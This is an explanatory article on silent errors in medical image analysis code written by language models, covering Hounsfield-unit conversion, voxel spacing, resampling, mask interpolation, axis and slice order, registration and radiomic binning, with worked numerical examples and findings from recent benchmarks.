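# Safety of Medical Image Analysis Code Written by Language Models: Silent Errors, Execution Checks and Self-Verification

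## Background: image analysis pipelines and the models that write them

Medical image analysis is the use of computer programs to extract information from scans such as computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound. A program may outline an organ, measure a tumour or estimate the probability of a disease. Until recently people wrote these programs by hand, usually with specialist software libraries. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them from a description in ordinary language. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it and revises it based on the result, in a loop. The safety problem is that a program can finish without an error message and still return a wrong measurement. Whether anyone notices depends on the program's steps and on how its code came into use.

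### From a stored scan to a clinical decision

A CT scanner measures how strongly each small block of the body absorbs X-rays. Hospitals store the result in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), typically as one file per slice. Each file holds the slice's pixel values and a header with information such as the slice's position and the spacing between its pixels. A pipeline is the series of steps that turns this stored scan into a mask, a measurement or a prediction. It first sorts the slices and stacks them into a three-dimensional array of numbers. Each element of the array is called a voxel. A conversion specified in the header gives the voxel's value in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT intensity scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1000.

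*Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-Based Context Engineering* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a CT scan of 512 × 512 × 196 voxels, with intensities from −1000 to 3000 HU and a voxel spacing of 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0 mm. Voxel spacing is the physical size of one voxel along each axis. The scan therefore has about 51 million voxels of 1.92 mm³ each and covers a block of roughly 41 × 41 × 59 cm. The array of intensities doesn't include the spacing, so the program has to keep the two together through every later step.

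These voxels are nearly four times as long in one direction as in the other two, so a texture measurement would depend on the lesion's orientation. Resampling deals with this by interpolating the scan onto a new grid, such as one of 1 mm cubes, which here almost doubles the number of voxels. In *Radiomics in medical imaging*, van Timmeren, Cester and colleagues (2020) write that most texture features need equal spacing to become independent of rotation. They found no clear recommendation on whether to resample to a finer or a coarser grid.

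The next step is intensity normalisation, which puts scans on a comparable scale. Hounsfield units have a fixed physical meaning, so a program can clip every CT scan to the same limits and rescale it. MRI intensities are arbitrary, so the usual method, as van Timmeren and colleagues explain, is to calculate the mean and standard deviation inside the region of interest and exclude voxels more than three standard deviations from the mean.

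Segmentation then produces a mask, the set of voxels that belong to one organ or lesion. A radiologist can draw it, or a neural network can predict it. The usual specialist tool is nnU-Net, a framework that configures its own preprocessing, network training and post-processing for each new dataset. A network normally receives a scan after resampling and normalisation, whereas van Timmeren and colleagues put segmentation first and then interpolate the image and mask together. Either way, the mask and image must end up on the same grid. If the mask of a lung lesion contains 5,000 voxels on the original grid, the lesion's volume is 5,000 × 1.92 mm³, or 9.6 mL.

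After measuring volume, some pipelines also compute radiomic features, which are numbers computed from the intensities, shape or texture inside a mask. Before computing texture, the program groups the intensities into bins, a step called discretisation. If a lesion's voxels run from −50 to 150 HU, bins of 25 HU give 8 grey levels and bins of 10 HU give 20, and the same formula will generally return different texture values. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative publishes consensus definitions of the features for this reason. *Radiomics analysis in medical imaging research* (Elmahdy and Sebro, 2023) notes that a single image can yield several thousand features. The result is a table with a row for each patient or lesion and a column for each feature. Researchers select a few informative columns, fit a statistical model on some patients and test it on others.

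The output may inform a decision such as whether a lung nodule is benign or needs a biopsy, a use that Elmahdy and Sebro list. A simple measurement can matter as much. In cancer trials, measurements of the same lesions on successive scans help determine whether the disease has progressed, and the first progression sets the time to progression, a common trial endpoint. An error of a few millimetres at one visit could change the recorded date of progression. *LesionAgent* (2026) describes a system for reading scans in this way.

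### Scoring a mask

To judge a program's mask, researchers compare it with a reference mask, which experts have drawn or approved. The commonest score is Dice. For a program's mask A and a reference mask B,

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of voxels in A and A∩B is the set of voxels that the two masks share. Identical masks score 1 and masks without a common voxel score 0. Take the lesion above, with a reference mask of 5,000 voxels. If the program marks 4,000 voxels and 3,600 of them lie inside the reference, Dice is 2 × 3,600 / 9,000 = 0.80, and the program has underestimated the volume by a fifth. Had it marked 5,000 voxels with 4,000 inside the reference, Dice would again be 0.80 and the volume would be exactly right. Dice is also a ratio of voxel counts, so a wrong voxel spacing can spoil the volume and leave the score untouched.

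Boundary error needs a separate measure, the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95). HD95 is the 95th percentile of the distances from points on each mask's surface to the nearest point on the other mask's surface.

Neither score has a pass mark that applies to every task. On the tasks in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), nnU-Net averaged a Dice of 0.92 on a heart ultrasound dataset and 0.09 on a dataset of narrowed coronary arteries. A Dice of 0.6 could therefore indicate a faulty program on the first dataset and a remarkably good one on the second.

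### Three ways a model supplies the code

In the oldest arrangement, a researcher asks a chatbot for code, pastes it into a project, runs it and edits it by hand. *Cancer classification with radiomics in controlled preclinical models*, for example, used ChatGPT (4o-mini) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write and debug code. The person who pastes the code decides how much to check it.

In the second arrangement, an agent develops a frozen program, meaning generated code that runs unchanged on every case after development. Cao and colleagues gave coding agents a task description and labelled scans, let them build a segmentation program, froze it and ran it on all the test cases. AutoMedImg, built by Zhao and colleagues at Auckland and partner institutions, divides the work among several agents. One examines the dataset, another designs the pipeline, and others write the modules for data loading,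 the network, training and inference, with checks between the stages. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from a radiology group in Aachen that starts from a clinician's request in plain words. An agent makes up to 30 attempts to improve its code, each with a 40-minute run of training and validation, and keeps a change only if the validation result improves. The group used the test images only after the agent had finished.

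In the third arrangement, an agent receives a scan and a question and writes new code for that case, so there is no lasting program. Hoopes, Butoi and colleagues (2024) built *VoxelPrompt*, a system of this kind for brain imaging. Its language agent produces executable instructions step by step, and these call on a vision network to encode the scan and draw masks. In *LesionAgent*, by contrast, the language model chooses among 18 fixed tools and cannot execute code of its own. A deterministic engine measures the lesions, and the model cannot change how it does so.

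The difference matters because a team validates a program by running it on cases with known answers, counting the failures and inferring how it will do on later cases. That inference holds only if the later cases come from a similar population and are run through the same program. A frozen program meets the second condition. If it handles 300 representative cases without a failure, a standard statistical bound puts its true failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and that bound also applies to later patients from a similar population. A fault that validation misses will recur whenever the same circumstances do, which can harm more patients but also lets the team reproduce and repair it.

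When an agent writes new code for each case, each patient gets a program that nobody has run before. A team can still measure how often the agent succeeds, provided the model, its instructions and its tools stay the same. But that success rate is an average over many programs, not a measure of the one that produced a particular result. A copied script becomes a frozen program once its user stops editing it, and each later edit calls for a new validation. Some pipelines combine frozen and case-specific code. Cao and colleagues froze their programs, then let the agents adjust individual masks with case-specific code, and validating the frozen program does not cover those adjustments.

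### What makes an error silent

A silent error is a fault that lets a program finish normally and return a plausible but wrong result. For example, the program measuring the 9.6 mL lesion might treat every voxel as a 1 mm cube and report 5.0 mL. If the mask and the image had different dimensions, the program might instead crash with an error message. A reported volume of 0 mL or 40 litres would not be a silent error either, because anyone who glanced at the table would reject it.

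Whether a wrong volume looks plausible depends on who sees it and what else they can see. In a spreadsheet of several hundred lesions, nobody would notice 5.0 mL. A radiologist with the scan open is more likely to notice the error, since a round lesion of 9.6 mL is about 26 mm across and one of 5.0 mL is about 21 mm, but a 5 mm difference is easy to miss without measuring.

A silent error also differs from the ordinary limits of a method. A network trained on too few examples can produce a poor mask even when the code is correct. The harm to the patient can be the same, but the remedies differ. Correcting the code fixes a silent error in every case at once, while a weak network needs better data or a better design.

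Medical physicists write much of the small software used around radiotherapy, and they have begun to argue over this kind of fault. In the debate *AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance* (Witztum, Wang and Wang, 2026), Alon Witztum argues that model-written code can look polished and give plausible but incorrect results, and that an indexing or unit conversion mistake can spread through treatment planning. His opponent, Yi Wang, replies that such code reflects the habits of the human programmers it came from and needs no special checks. Both discuss radiotherapy software in general, and neither gives an error rate for imaging code.

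Software that reports an error can still be unsafe. *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026) discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its console displayed "Malfunction 54", but the manual explained the message in three cryptic words, and the operator could continue by pressing a key.

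A person or a program could catch the incorrect 5.0 mL result at four points, the earliest of which is execution. An agent usually runs its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, network addresses and resources the code can reach, and any error messages go back to the model as execution feedback. The faulty program raises no error, so this feedback does not reveal the fault. Zhao and colleagues criticize an earlier data-science agent on the same grounds, arguing that execution feedback alone can guarantee that code runs, but not that it follows the conventions of the field.

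Tests compare the output with an answer known in advance. The source of that answer is called the test oracle. In imaging, it can be a phantom, which is a synthetic or physical object with known measurements. A digital sphere on a grid of 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0 mm would expose the fault, but the same sphere on a grid of 1 mm cubes would not, because the mistaken assumption happens to be correct for that grid. In the radiotherapy debate, Witztum worries that a model asked to write both the program and its tests may build the same assumption into both.

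In self-review, a model reads its own code or looks at its output and then makes revisions, forming a self-verification loop. It might notice that the spacing is missing from the volume formula, or it might repeat the misunderstanding that left the spacing out. Clinician review comes last, when a qualified person inspects the output before it affects care. A clinician can use information from outside the program, such as the previous scan or the patient's symptoms. However, they can compare the mask with the anatomy only if the software displays both, and a report that gives only a volume, such as 5.0 mL, leaves them little to inspect.

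### How far generated imaging code is in use

As of late 2026, agents that build whole imaging pipelines are still research systems. Cao and colleagues drew their 13 tasks from nine public datasets, and AutoMedImg's developers used six established ones. Zhao and colleagues in Aachen also used public images for their five tasks. They call their result a proof of concept and say it still needs external validation, testing at several centres and prospective studies. Copied scripts are probably far more common than any of these systems, but a disclosure in a single paper doesn't show how common they are, and the share of imaging studies that depend on such scripts is hard to estimate.

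Clinicians are learning to build small tools by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in conversation and letting a model write the code. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) offers a session for people without programming training, *the future is prompted vibe coding for healthcare apps*. In *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges*, Carey interviewed the radiologist Kaustav Bera, whose group at Case Western Reserve University made five example tools, including a radiation dose reference and a dashboard for the safe use of contrast agents. As described, none of the tools processes a scan. The group warned that it had not checked them thoroughly for errors, and Bera advised using such tools for research rather than diagnosis.

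Radiotherapy departments have long written their own software for specialised tasks, because vendors see little profit in them. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* gives this reason for software that tracks stocks of the radioactive seeds doctors implant in tumours, a task that is clinical but does not involve image analysis.

The closest example to clinical use in imaging is a web-based calculator from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong for atlantoaxial rotary fixation, a rare disorder of the upper neck. Chong, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Vibe coding and LLM for Radiologists and beyond*. Junior radiologists who used it reported more confidence and a better grasp of the condition. The developers tested it on existing cases and reports but give no accuracy figures. The calculator appears to guide a radiologist's reading step by step,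 and the paper does not show that it processes images itself. Yang Kyun Park, who defends physicists writing their own code in the exchange with Moseley, concedes that vibe coding "has not been formally validated in clinical settings".

A search of the radiology and medical physics literature in late 2026 found no documented case of a hospital running a model-written image analysis program on its patients' scans, and no report of a patient harmed by one. This is weak evidence of safety, because the search did not cover recall notices, incident databases or reports of patient harm, where such a case would be most likely to appear.

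Yi Wang cites an estimate that models wrote or helped to write about 41% of all new code worldwide as of 2025. The estimate covers software in general, but he infers that makers of commercial medical software use the same tools, and he finds it reassuring that safety incidents have not visibly risen. Witztum replies that the tools reached this scale only in the past two to three years, that vendors need not disclose their use, and that no surveillance system labels incidents by the origin of the code. He seems clearly right on the last point, because without such a label an incident report could describe the harm accurately and still not show that a model helped write the program.

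## Errors in reading, resampling and aligning images

Before a pipeline can outline or measure anything, it has to read the stored numbers, put them on a suitable grid and, if there are two scans, align the scans. Each step depends on information that is in the file header but not in the voxel array, such as how to convert the intensities or which end of the array is the patient's head. Code that ignores this information usually still runs, because Python doesn't check whether the values in an array are correct. A crash, an automatic check on the range of values or a glance at the image may expose the mistake. Which of these works depends on the fault, and sometimes on an unrelated choice elsewhere in the program.

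### Converting stored values to Hounsfield units

CT files commonly hold intensities as whole numbers from zero upwards. The DICOM header supplies a slope and an intercept for converting them:

HU = slope × stored value + intercept.

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a stored value of 1064 converts to 40 HU, which is typical of soft tissue. A program can skip this conversion or apply it twice. The second mistake is easy to make because the common Python libraries differ. In pydicom, `pixel_array` holds the stored values, and the programmer has to convert them. SimpleITK applies the slope and intercept while reading the file. The line `hu = slope * image + intercept` is therefore correct after pydicom but repeats the conversion after SimpleITK, and it looks like ordinary imaging code in both cases.

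| Material | Stored value | Correct HU | Conversion skipped | Conversion applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 24 | −1000 | 24 | −2024 |
| Fat | 924 | −100 | 924 | −1124 |
| Soft tissue | 1064 | 40 | 1064 | −984 |
| Dense bone | 2024 | 1000 | 2024 | −24 |

Skipping the conversion to Hounsfield units, or applying it twice, does not cause a crash. Whether a person would notice the mistake depends on the normalisation that follows. If the program clips every scan to a soft-tissue window of −160 to 240 HU, skipping the conversion puts fat, muscle and bone above the window, so they all come out equally white. Converting twice puts everything except the densest bone below the window, so it comes out black. Anyone who opened either image would see that something was wrong.

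If the program instead subtracts the scan's own mean and divides by its standard deviation, neither mistake affects the mask when the slope is 1. Both shift every voxel by the same 1024 units, and subtracting the mean removes that shift exactly, so the network receives the same input as it would from correct code. The normalised image also looks normal. The error matters only if a later step needs true Hounsfield units, for instance to report the mean density of a lesion.

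In coronary calcium scoring, converting stored pixel values to Hounsfield units (HU) twice can produce a plausible but wrong score. Programs for this task conventionally count a voxel as calcified if it reaches 130 HU. If the conversion were skipped, the whole heart would pass that threshold and the score would be obviously wrong. Applying it twice subtracts an extra 1024 HU, so a plaque would need a true density of 1154 HU to count. Few plaques are that dense, so the program would return a score at or near zero, the same as for a healthy patient.

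A range check can catch both a skipped and a repeated conversion to Hounsfield units if it runs early enough. Air surrounds the patient in almost every CT scan, so the lowest values should be near −1000. They would be near 0 if the code skipped the conversion and near −2000 if it converted twice. Some scanners fill the corners outside the circular field of view with a value far below that of air, and a programmer who relaxes the lower limit to accept those scans may also let the double conversion through.

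An intensity-range check cannot detect errors in reading the file if it runs after clipping. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a test that their system, AutoMedImg, might generate to confirm that the preprocessed intensities fall within the expected HU window. If the pipeline has already clipped the intensities to that window, the test will pass even when the program has misread the file.

In positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which map the uptake of a radioactive tracer, the slope can change from slice to slice. When it does, code that applies the first file's slope to the whole scan will scale some slices wrongly.

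### Voxel spacing

The shortcut `volume_ml = mask.sum() / 1000` makes the same mistake of treating every voxel as a 1 mm cube. For a lesion of 10,000 voxels, each 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0 mm, it gives 10.0 mL instead of 19.2 mL. A range check on tumour volume would accept either figure, and inspecting the mask doesn't help because the mask is correct and the error is in the volume calculation.

The error becomes more serious when a program compares scans. Suppose this lesion shrinks to 9.6 mL and the hospital acquires the follow-up scan with 1 mm slices instead of 3 mm ones. Each voxel is now 0.64 mm³, so the smaller lesion contains 15,000 voxels. The faulty program reports 10.0 mL at the first visit and 15.0 mL at the second, an increase of 50% when the lesion actually halved. If both scans had used 3 mm slices, the program would have reported the halving correctly, so a team that tested it only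 on scans with identical spacing and checked only percentage change would miss the error.

DICOM headers record slice thickness separately from slice position, so code that reads the header can still get the spacing wrong. A scanner can reconstruct 3 mm slices every 1.5 mm, so that neighbouring slices overlap. Code that uses the thickness as the interval here doubles every volume. On MRI scans with gaps between slices, the same code gives volumes that are too small. The safe method is to calculate the interval from the recorded slice positions.

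Resampling can also cause errors in measured volume. On a grid of 1 mm cubes, the 19.2 mL lesion contains about 19,200 voxels. If the program then multiplies that count by the original voxel volume of 1.92 mm³, it reports 36.9 mL. As with converting intensities twice, each line of code is sensible by itself, and the error comes from combining them.

### Resizing in place of resampling

In spacing-aware resampling, the programmer sets the physical size of each voxel, such as 2 mm, and the length of the scan determines the number of voxels. A generic resize instead fixes the number of voxels and stretches or squeezes every scan to fit. The distinction is easy to miss because both interpolate an array and many libraries for ordinary photographs offer only the resize.

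A scan with 196 slices at 3 mm intervals covers 588 mm of the body, and one with 100 slices at the same interval covers 300 mm. If a program resizes both to 128 slices, the interval becomes 4.6 mm in the first and 2.3 mm in the second, so a liver 150 mm tall occupies 33 slices of the first and 64 of the second. If the program instead resampled both scans to 2 mm intervals, the liver would occupy 75 slices in each. Resizing can also severely distort a single scan. The heart MRI scans in ACDC, one of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues used, typically measure 215 × 228 × 10 voxels, so resizing one to 128 × 128 × 128 would shrink it in two directions and stretch it almost thirteenfold in the third.

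Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used a generic resize in place of resampling when it wrote a pipeline for FLARE22, a collection of abdominal CT scans in which the task is to outline 13 organs, and its program scored a Dice of 0.0067. The test was part of a comparison for AutoMedImg, in which existing coding tools and language models wrote complete pipelines for six datasets. Every tool and model received a prompt that set out the same stages, and could run commands and revise its code where its design allowed. People stepped in when a model could not solve a problem alone.

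That score was the best of three runs. If the predicted organ and the reference organ had 100,000 voxels each, they would share only 670. Five other agent frameworks scored between 0.51 and 0.76 on the same dataset, with three to six human interventions each, so the task was manageable.

Zhao and colleagues blame the resize, which they say corrupted the physical scale of the scans. This is plausible but probably incomplete. Many working networks train on resized images, and resizing alone would probably not lower a score this much. A Dice score this close to zero suggests that something else also went wrong, such as the program putting its masks back on the original grid with the axes in the wrong order. Replacing the resize with resampling and leaving the rest of the program unchanged would show whether the resize alone caused the failure.

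The researchers found the failure because FLARE22 includes reference masks. The program had finished and produced output they could score, so a check for crashes would have passed it. FLARE22 also contains 2,000 unlabelled scans, and on those the same program would have produced masks with no reference to score them against. A person who opened a few would probably have noticed the fault, given how little the masks overlapped the organs. A milder version would be harder to spot. If a program scored 0.6, a researcher could easily blame the difficulty of the task or the small number of labelled scans (50 in FLARE22).

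Segmentation programs written by different language models can score very differently even when the network design is fixed. In *LLM-driven Baselines for Medical Image Segmentation*, Arjomandi, Neubig and Kist (2025) used a tailored prompt to ask several language models for a program built around U-Net, a standard segmentation network. Dice scores for the best and worst models differed by up to 85% on the Bolus dataset, 86% on BAGLS, which consists of endoscope images of the vocal folds, and 87% on a set of brain tumour images.

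They also counted coding errors. Code from o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran without an error the first time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's had 15 errors and Llama 3.1 405B's had 11. These counts are useful for choosing a model, but they would miss a skipped intensity conversion or a wrong spacing, because neither raises an error. A low Dice score also doesn't identify the faulty step, which could be in the preprocessing, the training settings or the scoring. The group, joined by Franziska Mathis-Ullrich, published a journal article on such baselines, *From Prompts to Pipelines*, in MELBA (Machine Learning for Biomedical Imaging) in March 2026.

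The models in the 2025 study are now old, but Zhao and colleagues found that newer ones still needed help with preprocessing. Proprietary language models required 5 to 12 human interventions, and commercial coding tools required 5 to 17. People using the coding tools mostly guided the design and specified the preprocessing. The final scores of those tools therefore include human corrections and overstate how well the unaided code would have handled spacing and intensity.

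### Interpolating masks

Linear interpolation works well for resampling a scan, because 40 HU is a reasonable estimate halfway between 20 HU and 60 HU. In a mask, the numbers are only names for organs, so interpolating between them can produce the wrong label. If 1 stands for liver, 2 for right kidney and 3 for spleen, linear interpolation halfway between liver and spleen gives 2, which labels that point as right kidney. Correct code copies the nearest label, or interpolates each organ separately and then picks the organ with the highest value at every voxel. A plausible mistake is to pass the image and the mask through the same resampling function with the same settings.

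This can happen even when the organs don't touch. In a mask with slices 3 mm apart, the top slice of the spleen might hold the label 3 and the next slice 0 for background. Resampling to 1 mm adds two layers between them, and linear interpolation gives them the values 2 and 1. The mask now shows a layer of right kidney above the spleen and a layer of liver above that. If the flat top of the spleen has an area of 50 cm², each layer adds 5 mL to the wrong organ. With a similar layer below the spleen, the right kidney gains 10 mL, which is about 7% of a 150 mL kidney and well within normal variation.

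A check on the range of labels passes, because 1 and 2 are valid labels. A comparison of the labels present before and after also passes if the scan already contained a liver and a right kidney. A coloured overlay of all the organs would show thin rims where none should be, but a view of the spleen alone would not show them.

When a mask labels only one lesion, interpolation can't create a false label for another organ, but it can still change the lesion's size. For example, a lesion that occupies two slices at 3 mm intervals is 6 mm tall. Linear interpolation to 1 mm leaves fractions at its upper and lower edges. If the program keeps values above one half, the lesion stays 6 mm tall. If it converts the values to whole numbers with `astype(int)`, the fractions all become 0 and the lesion shrinks to 4 mm. If it keeps everything above 0, the lesion grows to 8 mm. A 2 mm change is trivial for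 an organ 200 mm tall, but it is a third of this lesion's height, and all three masks would look reasonable on screen.

This fault can also go undetected in the comparison that exposed the GPT-oss program. Evaluation code often resamples the reference mask to match the program's output. If it uses the same faulty function, it adds the same rims to the reference, and a network trained on such masks is scored as correct when it reproduces them. Scoring on the original grid, against reference masks that the generated code has not altered, avoids the problem.

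### Axis order, left and right, and slice order

The same scan can have its axes in different orders in Python, depending on the library that loads it. SimpleITK uses the order x, y, z for images, but when it converts them to arrays in NumPy, Python's standard array library, the order becomes z, y, x. NiBabel, a common reader for the NIfTI research format, normally keeps the order in the file, which is typically x, y, z. If a program loads a scan of 512 × 512 × 196 voxels with one library and its mask with the other, the shapes don't match, and the first operation that combines them is likely to crash. The crash exposes the error, but resizing both arrays to 128-voxel cubes first would hide it, because their shapes would then match whatever their orientation. Swapping only the two in-plane axes doesn't cause a crash on this scan even without resizing, because both axes have 512 voxels.

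Spacing can also be mismatched, because SimpleITK still lists it as x, y, z after the array has become z, y, x. Suppose a scan has 0.8 mm pixels and 3.0 mm between slices. A program that pairs the two lists in order would assign 0.8 mm to the interval between slices and 3.0 mm to one of the in-plane directions. This makes lengths wrong. A round 12 mm nodule spans 4 slices and 15 pixels across, and the program would report its longest diameter as 45 mm. The volume would still be correct, because the product of the three spacings is the same in any order, so a test that checks only volume would miss the error.

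Code can confuse left and right because imaging formats define their axes differently. In DICOM and ITK, the toolkit behind SimpleITK, the first coordinate increases towards the patient's left and the second towards the back. In NIfTI, the first increases towards the right and the second towards the front. Converting a position between the two means reversing the sign of both coordinates. Suppose a tumour lies in the right lung at (−60, 20, 110) mm in DICOM coordinates, with the origin on the body's midline. The correct NIfTI position is (60, −20, 110). If the program leaves out the conversion, the tumour moves 120 mm sideways, into the left half of the chest. A range check would accept this position because it is still inside the body. The error would probably be obvious if the point were drawn on the scan, but not in a table that lists the tumour in the left lung.

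Code can also ignore the matrix in a NIfTI header that maps each array index to a position in the body. Two files from one patient can store their voxels in opposite left-right directions and both be correct, provided that the program uses the matrices. The expression `image[mask > 0]` ignores them, so if a scan and mask are stored in opposite directions, a mask of the right kidney selects voxels roughly where the left kidney lies, and their mean intensity looks normal. Zhao and colleagues address this kind of fault in one of AutoMedImg's criteria for a CT pipeline's design: the program should bring scans to a common orientation before resampling them.

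If a program flips the scan and mask left to right together, the mask still lines up with the scan, so the Dice score doesn't change. A radiologist would notice the error in an abdominal scan because the liver would be on the wrong side. But the two halves of the brain look so alike that a flipped brain scan can pass for a normal one, and the report would then place a tumour in the wrong hemisphere.

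Code can also load the slices in the wrong order. The obvious Python expression, `sorted(glob("*.dcm"))`, sorts the slice files by name. If the names run from IM1 to IM196 without leading zeros, alphabetical order puts IM10 and IM100 straight after IM1, and IM2 comes 109th. Correct code sorts by the slice positions in the header.

Alphabetical sorting would split a 19.2 mL lesion on slices 95 to 104, putting slices 100 to 104 near the start of the array and slices 95 to 99 at the very end. At 3 mm intervals, the two halves would lie more than half a metre apart. The total number of lesion voxels would be unchanged, so a program that only counts them would still get the right volume. Many pipelines, however, keep only the largest connected piece of a mask, which would discard about half of the lesion and leave roughly 9.6 mL. The code wouldn't crash, and someone scrolling through single slices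 might see nothing odd because each slice is intact, but a side view would show that the slices are out of order.

Leading zeros in file names make alphabetical order match numerical order, but they don't show whether the slices are numbered from head to foot or foot to head. A program that guesses wrong turns the scan upside down, although each slice still looks normal by itself.

### Aligning two scans

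To compare a patient's scans over time, a program first has to correct for differences in the patient's position. This step, called registration, finds a transform that matches points in one scan with the same anatomy in the other. The program then uses the transform to resample one of the scans or its mask. The direction of the transform often causes confusion. For each voxel of the new grid, ITK's resampling function looks up the matching position in the old image, so it needs the transform from the new grid to the old image. Code that supplies the opposite transform moves the scan the wrong way.

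Applying a registration transform in the wrong direction doubles the misalignment if the transform is a simple shift. Take an unchanged spherical lesion 20 mm across, in a patient who lay 8 mm further to one side at the second scan. The two lesion masks have a Dice of 0.43 without registration and close to 1 with correct registration. The reversed transform lowers it to 0.06, and anyone who overlaid the scans would notice the error. The error is harder to notice when the shift is only 2 mm, where Dice is 0.85 without registration and 0.70 with the reversed transform. A reader could mistake the lower score for a real change in the lesion or for ordinary disagreement between two masks.

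*MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and partner institutions, tests whether models can carry out such steps and check them. The models worked in 3D Slicer, a widely used program for viewing CT and MRI scans, and in QuPath, which displays microscope slides. They chose from a fixed set of operations instead of writing free-form code, so the results don't give an error rate for generated programs. The results are still relevant to whether a model can keep track of coordinates, transforms and intermediate results, which code for these tasks also requires.

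Each model had to inspect a complete study, answer a question about it and supply evidence such as a slice or a coordinate. The benchmark used fixed rules to compare this evidence with masks and annotations hidden from the model. Its strict score credits an answer only if the evidence is also correct.

The evidence requirement made a large difference on lung scans that combine PET and CT. GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 for its answers about tumours but 0.03 on the strict score, and it located the tumour correctly in 7% of cases. The best strict score of any model was 0.14. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, since the questions were about categories such as tumour location and stage. A reader who saw only the answers could not have known that the model had usually pointed to the wrong place. On brain tumours, which are easier to find, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.73 with or without the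 evidence requirement.

Extra tools helped only partly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could run a segmentation network with a single command, its success in locating lung tumours rose from 0.21 to 0.48, but its strict score rose only from 0.14 to 0.22. When comparing brain scans over time, two models gave slightly fewer correct answers with access to registration than without it, and a third gave slightly more.

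The researchers then examined the records of individual failures. In one longitudinal MRI case, a model drew rough boxes on the screen, converted them to positions in the scan and reported lesion diameters in millimetres. Even a perfect conversion would not have made these measurements valid, because nobody had established that the boxes' edges matched those of the lesions. A program that multiplied the correct spacing by the width of an inaccurate mask would have the same problem, even though its result would be in the right units and look precise.

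Another case involved contrast-enhanced T1 MRI scans, on which active tumour often appears bright, and FLAIR MRI scans, which highlight swelling and other abnormal tissue. The model requested the transform for the contrast-enhanced scan, but the software applied the one for the FLAIR scan. The model then cited the contrast-enhanced scan as its evidence, although the aligned images on the screen did not match that scan. A script could make the same mistake by reusing the variable `transform` after a second registration had overwritten it. Both transforms have the same format, so the substitution would not raise an error.

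Registration was also inconsistent. Only three of ten runs on the same case completed the expected sequence of calculating the transform, applying it and displaying the aligned scans together. A program can easily detect an unfinished run by checking for every intermediate file. Without that check, a later step can load the original, unaligned follow-up scan, which has the right format and shows the right patient.

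In one lung case, the model produced an early segmentation close to the reference lesion but discarded it. It later placed a point in the wrong location and used the tool to segment whatever was there. The tool returned a mask around that point, and the model treated the mask as confirmation. Comparing both masks with the anatomy on the PET and CT images could have exposed the mistake, but the model didn't do this.

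## Errors in feature extraction, evaluation and statistics

After a pipeline reads a scan correctly and draws a good mask, it still has to compute features, fit a statistical model to them and estimate how well the model works. Errors in these steps are harder to spot than a flipped scan because the output is a table rather than an image, and few people know what a lesion's texture value should be.

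### Grouping intensities into grey levels

Texture features describe the arrangement of intensities, for instance how much neighbouring voxels differ, so they depend on the earlier discretisation into bins. IBSI's *Image processing*, a chapter of the reference manual from the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative, gives two formulas for numbering the bins. With a fixed bin width w, a voxel of intensity X gets

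bin = ⌊(X − Xmin) / w⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and Xmin is the lowest intensity in the mask or a minimum that the user sets. With a fixed number of bins N, the voxel gets

bin = ⌊N × (X − Xmin) / (Xmax − Xmin)⌋ + 1,

except that a voxel at the highest intensity, Xmax, goes into bin N.

In a CT lesion with intensities from −50 to 150 HU, a voxel of 40 HU is 90 HU above the minimum. With a bin width of 25 HU, 90 / 25 = 3.6, so the voxel falls in bin 4. With 32 bins, 32 × 90 / 200 = 14.4, so it falls in bin 15.

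The choice of method carries through to the texture features. One of the commonest, contrast, is the average squared difference in bin number between neighbouring voxels. Here is a row of five voxels from the same lesion:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Voxel 5 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity (HU) | −50 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 150 | |
| Bin, width of 25 HU | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
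| Bin, 32 bins | 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 32 | 126 |

Both programs are correct, but for the same tissue, one gives a contrast 14 times the other. If a researcher fitted a model to features from the first program and a later script computed them using the second program's method, the model would return a wrong prediction without any error message.

Implementations of the fixed-width method also differ in smaller ways. The formula puts the voxel of 150 HU in a ninth bin, although the range is exactly eight bins wide. NumPy's `histogram` function includes the upper edge in its last bin, so a script built on it would put that voxel in bin 8 and lower the contrast from 9 to 6.75. *Pipeline Modules*, part of the documentation of the popular feature-extraction library PyRadiomics, describes this difference. PyRadiomics also aligns its bin edges to zero instead of the lesion's minimum. In a lesion whose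 lowest value is −60 HU, a voxel of −20 HU falls in bin 3 in PyRadiomics and in bin 2 by the formula above.

Some test cases give the same result whether the code uses a fixed bin width or a fixed number of bins. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization Initiative* (2020) compared one toolkit that used a fixed width of 1 with another that used 6 bins. On a region whose intensities are the whole numbers from 1 to 6, these settings give identical bins. On the CT lesion above, the first would give up to 201 bins and the second would give 6.

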